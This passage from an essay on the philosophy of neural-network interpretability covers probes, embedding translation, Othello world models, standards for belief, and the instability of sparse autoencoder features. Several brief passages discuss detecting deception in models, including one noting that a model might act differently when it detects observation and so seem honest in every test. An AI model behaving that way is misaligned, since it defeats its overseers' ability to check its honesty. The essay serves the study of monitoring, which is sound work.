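In the experiment, the reference pattern was an average over five networks whose output neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a computer tried all 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and kept the one whose similarities came closest to the reference. Lässig also trained a small transformer for the same task on 800 networks and tested it on 200 others.

| Training | Digits identified by matching | Digits identified by the transformer | Pixel's distance from the centre (R²) |
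|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% | 0.695 |
| Standard | 38.3% | about 25% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | 10% | about 0 |

Random guessing would identify 10% of the digits. The networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits almost equally well, so how well a network performs does not show how distinctive its pattern of similarities is. Lässig suspects that dropout forces the neurons for similar digits to share features, making their weights more alike. In the standard networks, the true order often fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones.

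The transformer did much worse when it received only a neuron's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. Matching worked well between networks with middle layers of different sizes.

The last column of the table concerns the 784 input neurons. These have too many possible orders to try them all, so Lässig used only the trained transformer, which predicted how far each neuron's pixel lies from the centre of the image. R² measures how much of the variation in this distance the predictions explain, and equals 1 when they are perfect. Even perfect predictions would not locate a pixel, because at least four pixels lie at each distance.

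### How much ambiguity remains

Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I | R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I for someone who has R. For a given representation, it is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the probability of interpretation i. If all ten digits are equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the similarities leave only 4 and 9, and these are equally likely, it is 1 bit. If they leave one digit, it is 0.

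For the standard networks, matching gave the right digit 38.3% of the time. The ambiguity is greatest if the other 61.7% is spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, at about 6.9% each:

H = −0.383 log₂ 0.383 − 0.617 log₂ (0.617/9) ≈ 2.92 bits.

The similarities therefore removed at least 0.4 of the original 3.32 bits, or 12%. For the dropout networks they removed everything.

These figures depend on much background knowledge. Lässig measured H(I | R, C), where C includes the facts that the object is a neural network, that it learned to recognise digits and that the question is which digit a neuron stands for. Without these facts, there would be far more than ten candidates. Lässig replies that one can also recover some of this background from the weights. Another trained decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from those trained on items of clothing, with an accuracy of 99.8% for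 dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. But that decoder chose between only two options, and it had learned from networks with known training data.

### Where the names come from

The same problem affects the main result. The reference pattern came from five networks whose neurons already had names. If someone had swapped the names "3" and "8" in all five, the matching would have worked equally well, and every neuron for 3 would have been labelled "8". The similarities determine which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in another, but not that either neuron represents the number 3.

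Lässig anticipates the objection that the matching procedure is itself an external decoder, and replies that the procedure discovers structure in the networks, whereas the JPEG format is a convention that people impose. This is right about the correspondence between networks, since matching failed on untrained networks and so the procedure does not create the pattern it finds. The procedure also improves on an ordinary probe because it uses no labels for the network it reads. But it needs labels for some other network, and a decoder trained on thousands of networks, which Lässig proposes as a future step, would need labels too.

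Some patterns are not even distinctive enough for matching. When Lässig used only two output neurons, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Two neurons have only one similarity between them, and it is the same in both directions, so both ways of naming them fit equally well. As Lässig added neurons, accuracy rose from chance to ten times chance.

Relations among states cannot fix what each state means if their pattern is symmetrical, however many states there are. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven points are evenly spaced, rotating the names around the circle gives seven ways to label them, and reversing the order gives seven more. All 14 fit the distances perfectly. To tell which point is Monday, a researcher would need something that breaks the symmetry, such as a connection between two of the points and words about weekends.

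A developer looking for deception may face the two-neuron case. She may find that a model's states form two clusters and suspect that one goes with honest answers and the other with deceptive ones. She cannot tell which is which from the distance between the clusters, so she would have to examine how each relates to other states she can already interpret.

### Translating between models without examples

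Lässig's networks all learned the same small task. Several researchers have since tried to match the states of two much larger models without having names for either model's states. They work with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model produces for whole texts or images. Two models usually give the same sentence completely different embeddings. But in 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that well-trained models converge on similar distances between the things they represent.

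If that is true, it should be possible to translate between two models without having both models' embeddings of any one sentence. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec to do this. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, using different passages for each model. It learns to translate in both directions under several constraints: translations must be hard to distinguish from the other model's real embeddings, translating there and back must return the original, and the similarities between items must be preserved.

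To test a translation, they checked whether the nearest embedding in the second model came from the same text, usually among 8,192 candidates. Some of the text models share a base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation, so the results for models with different base networks are more informative.

| Texts or models | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 82–100% |
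| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| From text models into CLIP, a model of images and text | 0–35% |
| From CLIP into text models | 0–72% |

The training was also unreliable. For one pair of related models, 14 of 15 runs from different random starting points reached 80% accuracy, but for unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs, but someone with no matching texts to check against would need another way to recognise a good run.

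A simpler method avoids much of this trouble. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another. Dar then searches for the pairing of clusters that makes the two models' sets of similarities agree best. This is much like Lässig's matching, except that no cluster in either model has a name. Dar repeats the process 30 times and uses the clusters as landmarks to find a rough first translation, which further steps improve. The translation is linear and nearly a pure rotation, so it leaves distances almost unchanged.

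With about 26,000 embeddings from each model, Dar's method ranked the correct text first in 96–100% of cases for all 20 source–target model combinations. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of models often gave a poorer solution until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30, and accuracy was still about 90% in the rare failures that remained. So for these models, a less flexible decoder than vec2vec's, fitted without labels, recovered nearly everything that vec2vec's did.

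Matching images with text is a harder test because the two models take different types of input. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, found that pairwise distances alone are often enough to match embeddings of images with embeddings of text. They also built an image classifier that achieved non-trivial accuracy without using any image-text pairs.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compares seven vision models with three language models on captioned photographs, without telling the method which caption goes with which photograph. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer to a translated item than its true partner was, compared with 22.3% for Dar's method. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, the figure is 0.06%. The new method also classified images into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for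 guessing. It failed for models whose distances were not similar.

These results support the structural view better than the digit networks do. A language model that has never processed a photograph and a vision model that has never processed a sentence arrange their states in partly similar ways, most likely because both learned from products of the same world. But the match is crude, and a match between two models does not establish what either model's states are about. Jha and colleagues could extract the subjects of private emails from translated embeddings because they had translated the embeddings into the space of a model they already knew how to read, just as scholars could decipher the real Rosetta Stone because they could read its Greek.

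### Newman's objection

One proposal is to replace the known model with the world itself, so that a set of states represents some things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things. The mathematician Max Newman showed in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) why this requirement is too weak. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world.

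Suppose a network has three states, and the first two are similar to each other but not to the third. We can find the same structure in the Moon, a kettle and Napoleon if we call two things "linked" when one is the Moon and the other is the kettle. The Moon and the kettle are then linked, and Napoleon is linked to neither. We could do this with any three things, and for any other structure with any group that has enough members. So if we say only that *some* relation among a group of things has a certain structure, we say little more than that there are enough of them. Newman raised this objection against Russell, who admitted in a letter to him that it was right.

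This is the same trick as with Putnam's stone, where someone defined the labels after the fact to make them fit. David Lewis gave a general answer to such tricks in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He was responding to a later argument of Putnam's, but his answer applies to Newman as well. Lewis held that some properties and relations are more *natural* than others. Having the same mass marks a real similarity between things, while being "linked" in the sense above only means appearing on a list. For Lewis, an interpretation that relies on natural relations is better than one that relies on contrived relations, and this is a fact about the world, not about our preferences.

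Newman's objection does not undermine Lässig's result, because cosine similarity is a simple relation applied in the same way to every network, and the untrained networks show that a match is not guaranteed. The objection matters when we ask what the neurons are about, since the digits also stand in many relations to one another. The neurons' similarities probably reflect how alike the digits look, but the 45 numbers do not rule out that they reflect some contrived relation among ten other things.

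Lewis's answer would exclude both the contrived relation and the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, since each is little more than a list. It helps less in choosing between two readings that are both fairly natural. Lewis measured a property's naturalness roughly by how briefly it can be defined from the most basic properties of physics. By that standard, an intention to deceive is far from natural. If a simpler property, such as the length of a sentence, fitted a model's states equally well, Lewis's criterion would favour it even if the more complicated reading were true.

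### Meaning from outside the network

A different objection is that relations inside a network don't settle what its states mean. *Externalism* is the view that what a state or a word means depends partly on its surroundings, and Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply it to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. In their example, someone lives among water and so has beliefs about water. Another person with the same internal organisation who lived among some other clear liquid would have beliefs about that liquid instead.

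Cappelen and Dever's main case is an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. She asks why this number is about her creditworthiness, and her bank shows her about 150,000 connections between neurons, which do not help. The network's history is more informative. Its designers trained it to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given in old credit cases, and with other training data the same starting network might have ended up assessing people's political views. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside a network to looking in a banknote's threads or molecules for its value, which depends on what people do with the note.

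The digit networks can illustrate the point too. A distant community could use the same ten shapes as letters and train an identical network on identical images. Every weight and every similarity would be the same, but the neuron that stands for the number 3 here would stand for a letter there. A defender of the structural view could reply that both neurons represent the same shape, and that the relations fix this shared content. That reply is reasonable, especially for someone like Lässig, who is interested in experience, but anyone who gives it must accept that the relations do not fix the meaning that the users of either network care about.

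Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of human meaning must be adapted before they can be applied to AI. One such theory holds that a person's visual experience represents a snake because noticing snakes helped our ancestors survive, and AI systems have no ancestors of that kind. They therefore want to remove the features of these theories that only humans have, while keeping enough detail for the theories to be informative.

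Cappelen and Dever's criticism of interpretability research goes too far. All the states of a language model have the same training history and the same users, so these facts alone cannot explain why one state is about Warsaw and another about Beijing. They allow that internal states may help to fix content, and a developer needs that contribution to know which state to monitor. If externalism is correct, she also needs facts about the network's past and surroundings. Those facts do not depend on her choice of decoder, so they could still help to make one decoder right.

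### When a correspondence counts

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) combines relations inside the model with facts outside it. He accepts that structural correspondences are too common to amount to representation. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but they would not represent the asteroids, because the match does not help explain how the frog survives.

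Like Shea, Williams holds that a correspondence can give states their content only if the system exploits it. For the system to exploit it, later processing must respond to the relations among the states, and the system must succeed at its tasks *because* those relations match the relations among the things represented.

Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied language models that answer questions about capital cities and found that certain layers turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activation. When they added the same list while the model was processing "China", the answer tended towards "Beijing". So the model appears to respond to a relation between states, although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

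The second condition is harder to establish for a model that only receives and produces text. Researchers have found that language models' states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and that states for events lie in order of date. But the way people use colour words may mirror the relations among colours. The model could therefore be using a correspondence between its states and the statistics of text, and the states' resemblance to the real colours would be a side effect.

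What counts as success also depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to state facts but right if its task is to predict the next word people are likely to write, even though its states are the same in both cases.

Williams identifies a model's task by how it was trained. A language model first learns only to predict text, and this training would not correct a false answer that was also the most probable one. Many models then go through a second stage in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty. Williams argues that these models can acquire the task of answering truthfully, because the ratings depend on what the answers mean. He adds that a model trained only on prediction might still represent facts about the world as a step towards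 predicting text.

Williams proposes testing which correspondence a model exploits by adjusting its states to match either the real world or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. This test is possible only where the two differ. For instance, people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. They used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the states for cities away from their correct positions. The models became considerably worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing the states towards the correct positions helped only a little. As Williams notes, the researchers scored the answers by geographical fact, although both models had learned only to predict text. They also did not try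 the corresponding adjustment for the statistics of text, so their result does not settle whether the models rely on a map of the world or a map of how people write about it.

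## The view that decoder and meaning can only be tested together

When Chen and colleagues shifted the states for cities, they assumed that the models represented where the cities are, and that they did so along the directions the probe had found. If the shifts had changed nothing, either assumption could have been wrong. According to the last of the five views, every reading of a network combines a hypothesis about what a state represents with a hypothesis about its format, and only the two together predict anything. On this view, researchers cannot fix the decoder independently of the meaning, and they do not need to.

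### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It was trained on 20 million random legal games without being given the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time afterwards. It had not simply memorised games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

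Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, which was not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe could hardly have been computing the board by itself. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

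Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the accuracies they report at the best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
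|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The first and last rows have the same network and type of decoder, and differ only in content. To see why this was enough, let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1, that is, when it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's. This is the diagonal labelling of the square again, which no straight line can reproduce. If the network stores ownership along one direction and the turn along another, a linear probe for colour must fail, but a non-linear probe can combine the two.

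The linear colour probe's score fits this explanation. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would get about 76% right, so the linear probe had apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

### Trading content against format

We can change the decoder and the content together in the same way for any reading. Suppose a decoder g recovers some content Z from the activation h, so that g(h) = Z. If r is any reversible re-description of Z, then r(g(h)) = r(Z). Applying g and then r to recover r(Z) therefore fits the data exactly as well as applying g to recover Z.

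Nanda and colleagues consider a network that calculates gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose one of its neurons has the squared distance as its value. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

In the Othello case, there are still reasons to prefer ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs are the current player's own. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that did not depend on probe accuracy. Some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. Such heads would be of little use in a network that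 represented discs by fixed colours.

Interventions did not distinguish between the two readings. Both groups edited the network's activations to change a disc's owner or colour, then compared the moves it predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 after an edit with the non-linear colour probe, and 0.10 after adding the ownership direction.

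The finding that language models trained on Othello learn the board seems robust. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the board's layout and similar board features.

### What a failed test refutes

*Use and usability* describes the general pattern. A typical hypothesis has three blanks: *this information* is represented in *this layer* in *this format*. One example is that an image-recognition network represents the pose of an object in its middle layers, in a form that a linear decoder can read. Anyone can test this by training such a decoder. But the test is of a conjunction:

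if the content and the format are both right, decoding succeeds;

decoding fails;

so the content or the format is wrong.

When a probe fails, the failure does not show whether the decoder or the assumed meaning is wrong. Linear probes failed to read the color of the pieces on an Othello board from a network's activations. Li and colleagues recovered the colors with nonlinear probes. Nanda and colleagues kept linear probes and succeeded by reading whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than its color.

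Another way to repair a reading is to say that the network made an error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose an area of the brain responds the same way to faces and outlets. It may represent faces and be mistaken about outlets, or it may represent "a face or an outlet" and be right every time. *Use and usability* suggests considering the system's goals when choosing between these interpretations. People need to recognise other people, so it makes sense to treat the response to the outlet as an error. But the paper adds that decoding alone cannot settle a disagreement about which goals matter.

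The deception probe that flagged harmless fiction raises the same choice. The probe may have been wrong about the state, or it may have correctly detected something broader than deception, such as "text that need not be true".

### Interpreting Karl from scratch

Philosophers studied this problem in people before it arose for neural networks. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without knowing anything about the speaker's language or beliefs, and called the task *radical interpretation*. Suppose Karl says "rabbit" whenever a hare runs past. He may be mistaking hares for rabbits, or his word "rabbit" may cover both animals. We need to know what he means to tell what he believes, and vice versa.

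Desires add another unknown. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry. He would do the same if he wanted to get wet and thought umbrellas attract rain.

Davidson's answer was to assign beliefs, desires and meanings all at once. Following the principle of charity, he preferred the assignment that makes Karl mostly right about obvious things and reasonably consistent. One observation fits many assignments, but further observations rule some out. If Karl runs for shelter when it starts to rain, for instance, he probably doesn't want to get wet.

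In 1974, David Lewis proposed a version that gives the interpreter more evidence. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about Karl and has to "solve for the rest". Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers notes that researchers come much closer to having such complete knowledge of an artificial network, because they can record its weights and activations.

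Davidson accepted that several assignments of meaning might fit equally well, and compared them to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Describing Othello pieces by colour or by owner is similar, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. But "the model intends to deceive" can't be converted into "the model is playing a role" in this way.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

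Chalmers wants to extend this programme to AI systems. Most interpretability researchers look for concepts, but he argues that safety requires identifying *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active does not show whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if a system represents that a war has broken out, it matters greatly whether this is a belief or a goal.

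His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

To write such a log, researchers need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers finds that many existing theories rely on information, use or both, the first two of Harding's criteria. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use is often compatible with several possible contents. Many philosophers therefore combine the two, as the Othello researchers did in practice when they used probes to test information and interventions to test use.

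Present methods are far from producing a thought log. A standard probe tests for one proposition at a time, and researchers have to know when that proposition is true to train it. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that goes a little further. One probe detects names in the activations, another detects countries, and a third matches the names to the countries, which yields propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method still covers only the kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance.

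Goals are harder to identify. Chalmers starts from the principle that, roughly, a system has a goal if it acts in ways that would achieve the goal if its beliefs were true. To apply this principle, a researcher needs to know the system's beliefs, just as we had to know what Karl thought about umbrellas.

### Four standards for a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein make the joint test more specific in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They start with a candidate state together with a decoder for it, and ask how well the pair meets four standards:

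- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should mostly be true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should assign about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use.** The model should use the representation in producing its output.

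The better a pair meets each standard, the more useful it is to think of the state as a belief. The standards also concern usefulness to people, so a state that nobody could measure would not qualify, even if it worked like a belief inside the model.

These standards exclude many arbitrary decoders. A lookup table fitted to statements about geography would fail on medicine. The coherence standard is especially helpful because a researcher can check the two probabilities for Paris without knowing where Paris is. But a decoder that swapped "true" and "false" throughout would also pass the coherence check, since the two probabilities would still add up to 1. The accuracy standard excludes the swapped reading on the assumption that the model is mostly right about familiar subjects, which is a form of Davidson's principle of charity.

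### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because its behaviour gives so little evidence of what it believes. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model cannot be paid if it wins and may not care about money.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this puts too much weight on internal evidence. Because relabelling the Othello squares changed the results so much, they warn that a probe for truth might do as well or better if the label were "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" instead of "true".

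Their main objection is that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while believing the opposite. What she accepts guides what she says, and she keeps it consistent. The difference appears only when the situation changes. Beliefs respond to evidence, whereas what someone accepts also depends on what is at stake. An interpreter would therefore also have to observe the lawyer outside the courtroom to tell which of her states are beliefs.

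Friedman and Duede support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only when they watched fish hunting. Using such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, the equivalent of watching the fish hunt would be to vary its conversations, including its instructions, the tools it can use and what came earlier in the exchange.

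Some models can now search the web, write code and send e-mails, which gives researchers more behaviour to observe. But behaviour is ambiguous too. Friedman and Duede mention that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and so could seem honest in every test. Their argument is therefore a good reason to add behavioural evidence to internal evidence, but not to replace it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* likewise treats both internal representations and stable dispositions to act as necessary for beliefs and desires. It finds strong evidence that language models have the representations, but inconclusive evidence that they have the dispositions.

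### A gloss, a fact or a useful pattern

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that even if a reading passes all these tests, its content is not a fact about the system. Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. On this account, a theory of a brain mechanism consists of the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and the things in the environment that the mechanism's states reliably accompany. These are enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds or fails. The content is a *gloss* that scientists add to connect the theory with what their readers care about.

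For example, a brain state that occurs when a person sees a face also occurs when the person sees a face-like shape, such as two dots above a curved line. A scientist describes the state as representing faces because she wants to explain face recognition. If Egan is right, the name of a probe always depends on the interpreter's interests, even if nothing else about the probe does.

Heemskerk replies with a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from face-sensitive cells in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin colour and texture. Each cell uses its own 50 weights to compute the face's position along a direction. Heemskerk argues that since all the cells compute the same kind of function, only content distinguishes the shape cells from the appearance cells.

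He also argues that a state can represent only what the rest of the system can decode, just as the bees' dance would not represent temperature if the other bees ignored the difference in speed.

This reply narrows the range of possible contents, but it does not refute Egan. She can say that cells with different weights compute different functions, and that her theory already includes what the cells respond to. Heemskerk answers that the weights make sense only in relation to properties of faces, but Egan allows a theory to mention those properties. Chang and Tsao also had not shown that the brain reads the cells the way they proposed.

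Heemskerk agrees with Egan that the word "face" is a gloss in this study, because the researchers never defined it as precisely as they defined "shape". By that standard, "deceptive intent" would need a similarly exact definition before it could be more than a convenient name for what a probe detects.

Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail and so helps predict what will happen. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. A group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who recognises it can predict where it will be much later without working out every cell at every step. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the same sense.

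The Othello board meets this standard easily. A description of 64 squares predicts the network's moves, even after an intervention, and is much shorter than a list of the 512 numbers at each of its eight layers. But Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. His view explains why a good reading is more than an interpretation added by the reader, but it does not imply that there is only one good reading.

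### The charge of circularity

One objection is that testing content and decoder together is circular. Nanda and colleagues tried new labels based on ownership, and a linear probe then succeeded. They take this success as evidence that the network represents ownership, but they also prefer those labels because ownership is linearly readable.

The reply is that an argument of this kind is circular only if it could not have failed. The ownership reading could have failed on the 1,000 games that Nanda and colleagues had held back, or when they used it to erase a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. Erasing discs this way instead reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

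One of their predictions failed, which would not have happened if the method were circular. If the network first works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the board does not explain everything the network does, and suggested that the network may also use simpler shortcuts late in the game.

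Astronomers faced a similar choice when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and proposed an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but no one found it, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's law. Changing one part of a joint hypothesis to save the other is legitimate if the new version makes a further testable prediction.

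However, joint testing still requires a researcher to limit the decoders in advance. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets their assumptions, so the joint hypothesis cannot fail. The researcher can revise the limit if she then tests the new version on fresh evidence.

She also has to count her attempts. Suppose she tries 20 combinations of content and format, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the successful combination would make it look much better supported than it is.

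When a reading passes a test it could have failed, the result still does not favour it over a rival that makes the same predictions. To tell whether a representation means deception or role-playing, a developer needs a situation in which the two readings predict different behaviour.

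## Do label-free methods find the same features twice?

The five views differ on how much of a decoder comes from the network and how much from the person who built it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to measure this because they learn directions without labels. If those directions reflect the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones, and if they reflect what the network has learned, an SAE should find little in a network with random weights.

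### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on activations from the language model Pythia 160M. Both used the same data in the same order, so only the seed differed. Each SAE learned 32,768 features, where a feature is one direction in the dictionary together with its entry.

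The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match features between dictionaries. They computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the features' directions and once for the encoder weights that detect them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows angles of up to about 46°, but random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so very few pairs would pass by chance.

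The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more with other seeds, and on average about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Some of the features that failed to recur were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted fairly well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. A feature can therefore have a convincing description and still be missing from the next run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

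### Changing the size of the dictionary

In the same experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. Size also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes. Some features of a larger SAE resembled those of smaller ones, while others captured information that the smaller ones had missed. They also trained SAEs on the feature directions of another SAE, which split those directions into smaller interpretable parts. They conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to arrive at one set of units that suits every task, and that the choice of size is subjective.

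Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more continuity across SAE sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

Their explanation is that the models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, so a small dictionary recovers the most common ones and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. An SAE with too few features to represent each atomic feature separately may merge several into one direction. For example, one feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers franchise, while the largest SAE had separate features for them.

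SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older label-free method that picks the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%.

These findings are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or only 2% of the largest dictionary. So there may well be a stable core of common features, but we can't infer from this how many of the remaining 98% would recur.

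### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of the language model GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They took one SAE as a reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

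reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match / 95.

A feature with a match in 19 of the other SAEs, for instance, has a rate of 0.2. The average rate was about 0.75. Around 52% of features were *stable*, with a rate of at least 0.95, and around 10% were *unstable*, with a rate of at most 0.05. The average is well above the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because their dictionaries were two and eight times as large.

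Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the features affect GPT-2's next-token predictions. They left some features out of the SAE's reconstruction, replaced the original activation with the result and ran the rest of the network. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% compared with 0.44%), so they left out four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, leaving out the stable features harmed the predictions much more.

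The unstable features mostly respond to surface details of the text. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. They used "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones.

The features that most influence the network are also the ones that recur, which is good for label-free methods on the whole. This is less reassuring for a developer who wants to detect deception. A deception feature would be rare if the model rarely deceives anyone in the SAE's training text, and rare features are less likely to recur.

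### The same plane with different axes

Unstable features rarely recur individually, but the subspace they span does recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features described a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network spreads its activations over a plane, and an SAE has three directions available for it. One run might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The two SAEs rebuild the activation (1.5, 0.87) as follows:

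- **First SAE:** 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87)
- **Second SAE:** 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87)

Both results are exact, and both use two features whose entries add up to 3, so a penalty on the size of the entries favours neither. But even the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the usual standard of 0.7, the SAEs share no features, although they describe the same plane.

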